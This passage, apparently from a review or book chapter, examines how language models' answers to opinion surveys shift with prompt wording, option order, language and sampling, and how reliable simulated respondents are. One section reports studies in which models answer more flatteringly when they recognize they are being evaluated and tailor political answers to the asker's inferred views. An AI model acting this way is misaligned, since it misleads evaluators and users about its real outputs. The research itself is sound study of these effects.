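Researchers have begun to use survey distributions to train models as well as to test them. Jo trained a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on 70% of the OpinionQA questions to match the probability of each answer letter to the share of people who chose that answer. The training used cross-entropy, as pretraining does, but the target was the whole human distribution instead of a single correct token.

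The trained model's mean Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions held out from training and 0.12 on those it had trained on, so it had not simply memorized the answers. The untrained model's average over the whole dataset was 0.22.

Much of the gain may have come from making the model less certain, which requires no knowledge of public opinion. Jo also tested the unchanged model with the single temperature that worked best across the questions. This alone reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement. The held-out questions may also have been easy to predict. Pew often asks the same question about a list of things, and OpinionQA stores each item as a separate question, so items from one list could have ended up in both the training and held-out sets.

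Training doesn't work equally well for every model. *Demographic Pluralism* tested a similar method, published by Cao and colleagues in 2025, on GlobalOpinionQA questions that the models had not seen in training. For a Mistral model, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.22 with training and 0.33 with a simple prompt that named the country. For a Qwen model, training gave a worse match than the prompt, at 0.54 compared with 0.39. Jo also found that models trained in a similar way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of their ability to write creatively.

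A low distance on held-out questions doesn't show that a model combines opinions as people do, because the score treats each question separately. Libovický tested whether models do this by comparing the correlations between answers to different questions, across conversations for the models and across respondents for the public. Mistral's sampled step-by-step answers were the closest to Americans' in the earlier table, at a distance of 0.022. But the distance between Mistral's correlations and Americans' was 1.62, while the same measure ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries.

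Jo's score of 0.13 also applies only to answer letters and to Pew's wording. It doesn't show what the trained model would write in free text, or whether its answers would change as people's do if "forbid" replaced "allow" in the question.

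## How model answers change when the prompt changes

Most scores like Jo's are based on a single way of asking. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the prompt changes but the question stays the same.

How much a change in phrasing matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time with one phrasing and 60% with another. It favors yes both times, but at most one of these percentages can match the public's. A move from 52% to 48% barely affects how closely the model matches the public, but it changes the model's majority answer from yes to no. If a phrasing adds ten points to every model's support, the ranking of the models stays the same. Many studies record only the most likely answer, so they would detect the move from 52% to 48% but miss the one from 90% to 60%.

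### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most say no when asked if they gave birth in the past year. Yet each model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions, as if the content made little difference.

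The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the labels. They put the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They then calculated:

A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1 ÷ number of options

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 whichever answer it labels. On a yes-or-no question, its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It will answer yes 80% of the time when yes is labeled A and 20% of the time when no is. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias persisted when the letter A appeared elsewhere in the list, so it was toward the letter itself.

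Averaging over the orders cancels the effect of the label. In the example, the average of 80% and 20% is 50%. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with base models, which have had no training as assistants, the averaged answers were almost perfectly even on every question, regardless of the model's size. Assistant models' answers were less even but not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

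Few Americans gave birth last year, so a model that had learned how Americans answer would not split its answers evenly here, even though the model itself has no sex and no children.

### Why even answers favor evenly divided groups

A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to share the opinions of whichever group is most evenly divided. If the model says yes to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time, its total variation distance from a group is how far the group's share of yes answers is from 50%, whichever side the group favors.

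| Group | Share saying yes | Distance from a model at 50% | Distance from a model at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 45% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Older people | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model that says yes 50% of the time looks much closer to younger people, although it leans neither way. If older people all reversed their opinions, so that 20% said yes instead of 80%, the model's distance from them would still be 0.30. The model that says yes 60% of the time leans the same way as older people but still scores closer to younger people, most of whom say no. Averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't fix this if one group is more evenly divided on most of them.

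Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed closer to groups whose answers were more evenly spread, both in the census data and in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This offers a simpler explanation for part of Santurkar and colleagues' results. They found that base models were closest to people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. In the surveys they used, these groups had the most evenly spread answers when people were grouped by income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly spread answers when people were grouped by age and marital status.

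Three of the largest assistant models did not follow this pattern on Pew's questions before their results were averaged over answer orders. The artefact may therefore not explain every assistant's results, but it is still a reason to distrust rankings of groups by their closeness to a base model.

### One-sided answers in newer models

Newer assistant models often put nearly all their probability on one answer. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders and with the answer labels swapped. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs when asked directly, and for 7 of 8 when told to answer as a survey respondent. Swapping the labels still changed some of the results.

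That result came from one small model, but larger ones behave similarly. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 of Pew's questions four times each at a temperature of 1. In most cases, the model gave the same answer letter all four times.

If a model always says yes, its distance from a group is the share of that group that doesn't say yes. In the table's example, that distance is 0.55 for younger people and 0.20 for older people, so the model seems closer to older people. If swapping the labels makes it always say no, the distances become 0.45 and 0.80, and it seems closer to younger people. A single reversed answer can therefore change both a one-sided model's distribution and the group it appears to represent.

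### Wording, labels and option order

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether models are less stable on opinions than on facts. They used four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and always took the most likely answer. The factual questions came from three knowledge tests, and the opinion questions came from the World Values Survey, the Political Compass Test and the ValueBench collection. They measured consistency, the share of a question's versions that produce its most common answer. If a model agrees with a statement in eight of ten versions, its consistency is 0.8.

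| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced with near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Instruction in a logically equivalent form | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Different answer labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Different layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Options in a different order | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Overall consistency was 0.85 for facts and 0.79 for opinions. Changing the wording made little difference, but changing the layout or labels, which people would hardly notice, made more.

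The figures for option order look too low. Four options have only 24 possible orders, and a model that picked at random would average about 0.35 over all of them. The researchers may have counted letters instead of the answers next to them, which would make a model with a stable opinion look inconsistent whenever that opinion moved to a new letter. Without option order, the averages are 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions, so opinions are still less stable, but only modestly.

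Other experiments confirm that option order matters. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times with each of ten kinds of change. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to over 2,000%, with the largest in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is the opposite of a preference for "A", so no fixed correction for position would suit every model and format.

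When the order of the options was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, the largest Llama model on 50%, and the smallest Llama model on none. But an exact match is a very strict standard for any model whose answers vary between runs. A model that answers yes with probability 0.6 whichever order is used would produce identical counts in two sets of 25 runs only about 12% of the time. Low figures therefore partly reflect chance, particularly for small models, whose answers varied more between runs of the same prompt.

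*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, as it played people from various groups. The paper reports that reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving every answer on a six-point scale by one step.

### How often the majority answer reverses

Researchers need to separate the effect of rewording a question from the randomness of asking it again. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which tests eight models for bias, does this well. It asked each question in five equivalent wordings and recorded which of two answers the model selected. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording changed the selection. But some selections would have changed without any rewording, and more attempts give more chances for a change. On a subset of 320 combinations, using three different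 wordings produced a change in 10.5% of cases on average, while repeating the same wording three times produced one in 6.3%. Randomness therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent wording effect in this subset.

Earlier models answered less consistently. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 World Values Survey questions to language models using eight prompts, and 56.3% of the questions received inconsistent answers. Most of the disagreements were small, since on 95.5% of the questions more than half of the answers were the same option or one next to it. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes how LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, gave very different answers about the importance of family depending on whether the prompt used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson therefore averaged over a set of paraphrases for each survey question.

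Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o, when made to choose between saving people from different countries, valued some nationalities' lives above others'. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared 11 countries and also found unequal preferences when the model had to choose. When "no preference" was an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced ranking therefore doesn't show what the model would say if free to decline. The forced choices may still be meaningful, since a person with a slight bias might also take the neutral option.

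### Earlier questions and requests for reasons

Most tests ask a model each question separately. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects the answers. Ten models simulated 7,530 participants in an American election survey, who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models answered the questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all in a single reply.

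For the largest Llama model, the Wasserstein distance from the real subgroups' answers was 14.7 points with separate conversations and 13.6 with a single reply. The distance changed much more for some smaller models, which changed the ranking. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seventh of the ten models with separate conversations and second when it answered the questions in sequence. The largest Llama model fell from third to seventh.

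The order of two questions can matter even more for differences between groups. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an American experiment in which 843 people said whether they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. Support fell when the housing was closer, and on a four-point scale it fell 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. Of the eight open models tested, Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to that difference, at 0.242.

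That close match depended on mixing the two question orders. The effect differed by 0.367 points between the orders, which is larger than the effect itself. Assuming the two halves of the sample counted equally, the extra drop among homeowners was about 0.06 when the question about nearby housing came first and about 0.43 when it came last. A researcher who used only one order would have concluded that the model either barely showed the human pattern or greatly exaggerated it.

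Cai and colleagues also asked three models to give a brief reason before choosing. Between 20.6% and 35.3% of the models' answers differed from those they gave when not asked for a reason. The software drew each answer partly at random, so some would have differed even with identical prompts.

### The language of the prompt

A model's political position can also depend on the language of the question. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. The table shows the models' economic scores on a scale from −10 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right).

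| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model was on the economic left in every language, but their ranking changed. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five changed order in Spanish or French compared with English, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average. Still, many of these reversals mean little. The three GPT models were nearly tied in English, within 0.07 points of each other, and all four economic reversals in Spanish came from one model, Mistral Large, moving from the least left-wing position to the most.

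The shifts between languages could come from the questionnaire, because translation can change a statement's meaning. To check this, the researchers made new machine translations of the English test. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version, but the results were similar. Of the 13 differences between languages that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 remained.

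Other studies disagree about how much language matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were furthest towards the libertarian left in English, whereas GPT-5.2 was further left in French in the newer experiment. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting guides in five languages and found hardly any differences. That study included only models that had already passed a robustness test, so it may have excluded the ones most likely to shift. Lerner and Yvon's *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites another 2026 study, in which Labat and colleagues varied the language and the phrasing together. They found that the effect of language depended on the question, and that base models' answers varied too much with phrasing for a survey to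 measure their leanings.

### Rankings of countries and models

Studies of cultural alignment compare a model with several countries to see which country's views it most resembles. Khan and colleagues tested how much these results depend on layout. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the answer scale and, separately, had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option.

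Both changes altered all five models' answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. On a four-point scale, an average shift of 0.114 equals about a third of answers moving one step in the same direction. A shift of that size could easily change which country a model seems closest to, since the countries are not far apart.

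Their result on imitating particular countries is less convincing. When told to answer as people from a given country would, the models were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other, or 1.9 times with an optimized prompt. But the models always gave their most likely answer, while a country's score averages many people's answers. If a country's people split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale, their average is 0.5, which matches none of the four options. Even a model with perfect information about the country would differ from the average on every such question.

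Rankings of models are more stable in some tests. In *BiAxisBias*, each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B came first every time. With the least typical wording, about one pair of models in seven changed order, and no model moved more than two places. Most changes were in the middle of the ranking, where Claude varied between third and sixth. A change of wording therefore seems fairly unlikely to reverse the order of two models unless their scores are close.

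### Issues on which answers hold steady

On some subjects, a model gives practically the same answer however the question is phrased. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on 107 controversial issues, with six neutral phrasings for each. In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including whether golf is a sport and whether schools should ban books, every model that completed the full test was this consistent. They also cite Moore and colleagues (2024), who found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were consistent across paraphrases, languages and types of question.

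The models disagreed on other issues. Most consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president, while Claude Opus 4's answers were evenly split. Opus 4 also refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, so its answers come from the remaining 16.7% of runs.

This stability makes it easier to tell which side a model's answers favor, but answers this one-sided still don't match those of a divided public. They may even be stable because they are so one-sided, since a small effect from the wording can't reverse a very strong leaning.

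Some conclusions also hold across prompts even when individual answers change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on collections of opinions and tested them with five prompt templates. The order of the answer options affected all the models, but training still strengthened the intended values under multiple templates.

### Whether models answer differently when they recognize a test

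Models seem to identify a list of lettered options as a test. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models to describe the person who was probably asking Pew's questions. In 94% of 353 replies, the models described this person as a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format.

Some evidence suggests that models answer personality questions differently when they recognize that they are being evaluated. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied how many items of a personality questionnaire a model saw. With more items, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could infer that they were being evaluated, and their answers moved towards traits that people admire. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found that nine models showed a large bias towards such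 answers on ordinary rating scales, but a much smaller one when choosing between two equally flattering descriptions. Neither study tested political opinions, where people disagree about which answer is admirable.

Models' answers to political questions seem to depend more on who appears to be asking than on whether the models are being tested. Törnberg and Schimmel selected the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. With no introduction, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. An introduction from a university researcher auditing AI changed these shares by at most 5 percentage points. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the shares fell to between 14% and 43%. The equivalent introduction from a progressive Democrat raised them to between 85% and 93%.

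The researchers conclude that the models were adapting to their audience, and that in ordinary tests they assume a left-leaning one. When the prompt had no introduction and asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Some of the shift may instead come from models treating "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. But an introduction from researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute, is harder to mistake for such a request, and it produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

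The university researcher's introduction may have had little effect because recognizing a test doesn't change the models' political answers, or because the models had already recognized the test without it. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three more introductions, from an ordinary American, a student and a retired person. These moved the answers to the 30 most partisan questions by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican's did. However, the ordinary American and the retired person said they were filling in a survey, and the student was doing homework, so the experiment can't show how the models would answer someone who raised the same issue mid-conversation.

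## Whether models are unstable in the way people are

People's answers also change with wording, answer options and question order, so one could argue that prompt sensitivity is harmless because a model that imitates people should share their sensitivity. The definition of distributional pluralism supports part of this argument, since a model that matches people on every prompt must also reproduce their wording effects.

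But the argument holds only if people and models are sensitive in the same way. A model would have to react to the same changes as people, in the same direction and to a similar extent, and ignore the changes that people ignore. Simulated respondents would also have to be about as consistent as real people when they answer the same question twice.

### Tests of human response biases

In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, including Llama 2 models and commercial ones from OpenAI, on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each made up of a question and an altered version of it. Some alterations tested for five biases that people show: agreeing with whatever a question states, favoring an option because of its position, reacting differently to "forbid" and "allow", and changing answers when the researcher adds a middle option or a "don't know" option. Three other kinds of alteration, such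 as typos, don't affect people's answers.

The models generally didn't show the human biases, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to question changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't. Some of the models' answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's. Models that matched overall human survey results more closely were not more likely to share human biases, so a good score on one version of each question is weak evidence of how a model would react to a rewording.

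Those models are now old, and later tests give mixed results. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' tendency to agree, using about 38,000 question variations in English, German and Polish. In people, the effect is around 10%. The models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human bias. However, the task was to classify legal texts, where people's tendency to agree may matter less than in opinion surveys.

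Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a questionnaire about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in 2020. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models answer as each person would. Parts of the questionnaire include statements with opposite meanings, so agreeing with both kinds reveals a bias toward agreement. On average, the models agreed slightly more than the employees, by 0.24 of the standard deviation between people. But the figure ranged from −0.54 for one Claude model to +1.26 for an Amazon model, so it makes little sense to say that models share one agreement bias.

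The strongest evidence that models have a human-like bias comes from answer order. Rupprecht and colleagues describe their models' preference for the last option as human-like, and Libovický interprets the results the same way. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that surveys of people find this preference more often than a preference for the first option, but that the effects are generally modest. The models may lean in the same direction as people, but some of those tested by Rupprecht and colleagues did so far more strongly. Whether the direction matches also depends on how people take the survey, since those who read the options themselves tend slightly towards the first.

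A model can also pass a test of human-likeness just because its answers are one-sided. Kang used the QQ equality, a regularity in human question-order effects. It holds that the share of people who give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions doesn't depend on which question comes first. A model that always says yes to one question and no to the other satisfies the equality, because the share is zero in both orders. Kang's small Qwen model gave very one-sided answers to most pairs, so meeting the equality would have been weak evidence that it reacts to question order as people do.

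### Reactions to framing

Models do better at predicting which messages will change people's answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study of 476 effects from 70 nationally representative survey experiments. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as accurate on average as human forecasters' predictions. This is the strongest evidence that models have learned something about how sensitive people's answers are to messages.

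Simulated effects can correlate strongly with human effects and still be the wrong size. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated an American experiment in which people read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending in five areas. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The correlation between the simulated and human effects was again 0.85, but messages moved opinions on their own subject by 0.64 standard deviations in the Qwen simulation and 0.10 among real people. The figure for Gemma 4, another open model, was 0.45.

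That difference would make a simulated topline badly wrong. If the public were evenly split and opinion followed a normal distribution, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would raise support to 54%, while a shift of 0.64 would raise it to 74%. A researcher could use the simulation to guess which of two messages is more persuasive, but not to predict the result of a poll that contains either one.

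Some human-like effects may also depend on a model recognizing the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B a choice like Tversky and Kahneman's, between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. Without any hint about the purpose, the model nearly always chose the certain outcome under both descriptions. When the prompt named the framing effect, the model chose the certain outcome 99.4% of the time when the options were described as gains and 37.5% when they were described as losses. The gap was 62 points, compared with 50 in the original human experiment.

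The gap grew to 79 points with invented scenarios unrelated to medicine, so the model had not simply memorized the original result. Human respondents show the effect without anyone naming it, but *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests that the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and simulated that result.

A model may describe a social effect correctly and still fail to reproduce it when simulating people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compared models' statements about social effects with the same models' simulations of people. Adding a model's own judgment about an effect to the simulation prompt raised the replication score from about 0.45 to 0.52, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Paraphrasing the instruction that assigned the roles changed the score substantially.

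### Simulated respondents who answer twice

People also change their answers even when the question stays the same. To compare this instability with that of models, Bang and colleagues used a survey of 622 Americans recruited online. The respondents used a seven-point scale to answer 14 questions on subjects such as climate policy, taxes and care for veterans, and most answered them again ten days later.

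Simulated respondents tend to be too alike, so researchers often try to vary them by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or giving each simulated person a life story. Bang and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen and found that they made each simulated person less consistent. Reliability was between 33% and 59% of the human level. Simulated people moved from one side of the scale to the other in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people, so a researcher who ran this simulation twice would see about twice as much change in opinion as really occurred.

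Comparing overall results would not have revealed the problem, because Bang and colleagues had already adjusted every simulation to match the results of a separate human sample, both overall and within each political party. The remaining differences were in which simulated people gave which answers, and whether they gave the same answers again.

Other results suggest instead that models can be at least as stable as people. Jenke and King used Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents, matched to the characteristics of their human respondents, and gave them the same survey. They report that instability was well below the human level, and cite this as evidence that few of their supposedly human respondents were bots. Bang and colleagues found similar results when they tested other models. Almost every kind of respondent simulated with Gemma switched sides less often than people did, and OpenAI's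 GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as reliable as people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employees. Reliability ranged from 0.52 for a DeepSeek model to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4, with a median of 0.87. In 23 of the 31 models it was at least 0.78, a figure for human reliability that they took from earlier research because the Lithuanian employees had answered only once.

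A model that answers an identical prompt consistently can still change its answers when the prompt changes. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same models the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian, the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points on the answer scale, about five times as much as between two runs in the same language. When Bang and colleagues repeated their test with reworded questions, every kind of simulated respondent became less reliable. They had no human answers to the reworded version, so it is unclear how much of this drop would also occur in people.

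### How readout and sampling affect stability

The conflicting results partly reflect how researchers obtain the answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a simulated person answering "yes". Two independent draws will differ 42% of the time. Lowering the temperature before drawing makes the same simulated person much more consistent.

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance of a changed answer |
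|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 99.6% | 0.7% |

At a temperature of about 0.45, this simulated person would match the 23% instability that Jenke and King found in people. But the match would result from a software setting, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model's answers vary for the same reasons people's do. Setting the temperature to get this match could also distort the overall survey percentages, since a lower temperature enlarges the majority.

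Bang and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer numbers for Qwen and Gemma and calculated how often repeated draws would agree. GPT-6.1-Sol's probabilities aren't available, so they compared two sets of its written answers instead. They conclude that low reliability is a problem of the open models' probability readouts. But Gemma's answers were stable under the same readout that made Qwen's unstable, so the models themselves must also differ, as the range in the Lithuanian study suggests.

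Written answers from a chat model can be very repetitive. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran GPT-4o 50 times on each of 100 combinations of a simulated person and a question from OpinionQA. Even at a temperature of 1, the model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the combinations.

Raising the temperature may not help when a model is this one-sided. In some of Jang and colleagues' other tests, the leading answer was ahead by 14 on the logarithmic scale from which software calculates the probabilities. Turning that into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 16.5 (14 divided by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3), but OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2.

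Findings about stability can also appear to conflict because they use different measures. If every person in a simulated public says yes with probability 0.97, only about 6% of them will change their answer when asked again, compared with 23% of real people. Yet the reliability of their answers is zero, because the simulated people don't differ from one another in any lasting way.

This is close to what happens with some current models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave GPT-6-sol the profiles of many different Americans, and on three of five questions, between 97% and 100% of the simulated people gave the same answer. In the main experiment, which simulated 640 people from another population, GPT-6-sol's results differed from the human results by 31 percentage points on average, about the same as the 30 points for the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

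### Opinions that fit together too well

Real people's views on different issues are only loosely connected, so knowing someone's opinion on climate policy doesn't tell you much about their opinion on veterans' health care. In Bang and colleagues' simulations, answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Simulated members of the same party were also more alike than real ones. The simulated public consisted of what Converse called ideologues, whereas he had found that most citizens were not ideologues.

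The problem was not smaller in newer and larger models. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most exaggerated correlations of the three models. It wrote all of a simulated person's answers in one reply, which may have made them more consistent with each other.

Making each simulated person less consistent reduces these correlations, but only because random error lowers any correlation. Suppose the correlation between two unrelated issues is 0.2 among real people and 0.5 in a simulation with no random error. Adding enough noise to lower the simulation's reliability to 0.4 reduces its observed correlation to 0.2, which matches the human figure even though the underlying opinions are still too strongly correlated. This is why Bang and colleagues compare methods at the same level of reliability.

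The paper's own method gives simulated people differences that stay the same each time they answer. For example, a strong Democrat might be "noticeably more conservative" than other Democrats on taxes but more liberal on regulating banks. Simulated people who follow politics less depart from the party line more often. On Qwen, at 90% of human reliability, the method reduced the error in the correlations to 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people.

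The improvement supports the view that much of the variety in public opinion consists of lasting individual differences. But the software assigned these differences at random, so the method imitates the structure of public opinion and doesn't show what any real person thinks. With one model, GPT-6.1-Sol, it also did worse than the simpler profiles when Bang and colleagues adjusted the results to match each party's answers.

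The Lithuanian study found the same excessive neatness in a very different questionnaire. Psychologists had designed its scales to measure related but distinct things, such as how well employees do their assigned tasks and how much they help beyond them. On a standard test of whether two scales can be told apart, 67% of pairs failed with the models' answers, compared with 33% with the employees' answers. The models also used less of the answer range. The standard deviation of a single person's answers averaged 0.79 points for simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones.

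Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five aspects of similarity, including distributions and correlations, into a score from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates each question's distribution and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 without any language model. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The copula had an advantage because it used the answers of 163 other employees, while the models saw only profiles. But researchers need such answers to check a model's correlations, and once they have them, they would gain little by adding a model.

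Exaggerated connections between attitudes can lead to false discoveries. Of seven chains examined in which one attitude might influence another through a third, none showed a significant effect in the human data, but four did in the models' combined answers.

### What one model's variation stands for

Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 70% of runs. The 70% could represent the share of people who say yes, or how often one ambivalent person says yes. It could also reflect the model's uncertainty about the population. If training led the model to treat 90% and 50% as equally likely shares of people who say yes, its probability of answering yes would be their average, 70%. Repeated runs of the same prompt would look identical in all three cases.

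*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies the statistical distinction between variation within people and variation between them. Sampling a model repeatedly with a fixed prompt measures how much its output varies, but it doesn't show that the model has reproduced the differences between people. To learn more, a researcher has to change what the model knows.

| Meaning of the 70% | What further information should do |
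|---|---|
| Many people who disagree | Details about one person should move that person's answers towards always yes or always no |
| One ambivalent person | Further details about that person should change little |
| Uncertainty about the population | Facts about the population should move the average towards 90% or 50% |

The theoretical case for reading variation in a model's answers as disagreement between people is strongest for base models, because pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often people write each answer. But the survey evidence is weak even for base models, since their answers were split almost evenly among the options once researchers averaged over the order of the options.

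This reading is even weaker for assistants. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released each stage of training, the average total variation distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the last stage of training as an assistant. Further training on code caused no such increase in a different model, so the problem seems to come from learning to follow instructions.

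If a model's variation represented human disagreement, its answers should also vary most on the questions that divide people. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested this with situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. It compared how much models' answers varied across simulated people with how much human respondents disagreed. The correlations were low, so the models' variation was a poor guide to which situations divided people.

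Using many different models doesn't solve the problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a vegetable, and compared their answers with those of American undergraduates from around 2004. With one vote per model, the most popular answer got 75% of the votes on average, compared with 34% among the students. The models' spread was equivalent to about 2.2 equally common answers per category, and the students' to 8.9. These categories don't involve opinions, but the result shows that a hundred models can vary much less than a narrow group of people.

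### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

Much of the method for surveying people also works for models. Researchers can give a model two versions of a question, repeat each one to measure random variation, and average the results across versions. As with people, a single result is specific to the wording that produced it.

The comparison fails when researchers treat runs or simulated respondents as separate people. In a survey of 1,000 people, some favor the first option, others favor the last, and some are tired or misread a word, so their errors partly cancel. But 1,000 simulated respondents all come from the same model, so a bias toward the last option can affect all of them. Adding more simulated respondents makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. Consistent with this, *Bias Cascade* found that success in reproducing social effects depended on the model and the wording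 of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated respondents.

Jang and colleagues used prompt sensitivity to make a model's answers more varied. They changed the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from one simulated person to the next. On OpinionQA, this reduced the average distance from the human results by 21%, from 0.46 to about 0.36. So prompt sensitivity can improve the overall results, but the added variety comes from changes in formatting, which are unrelated to why people disagree. Asking GPT-4o to state the percentages directly gave a distance of 0.22.

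## What a valid measurement would require

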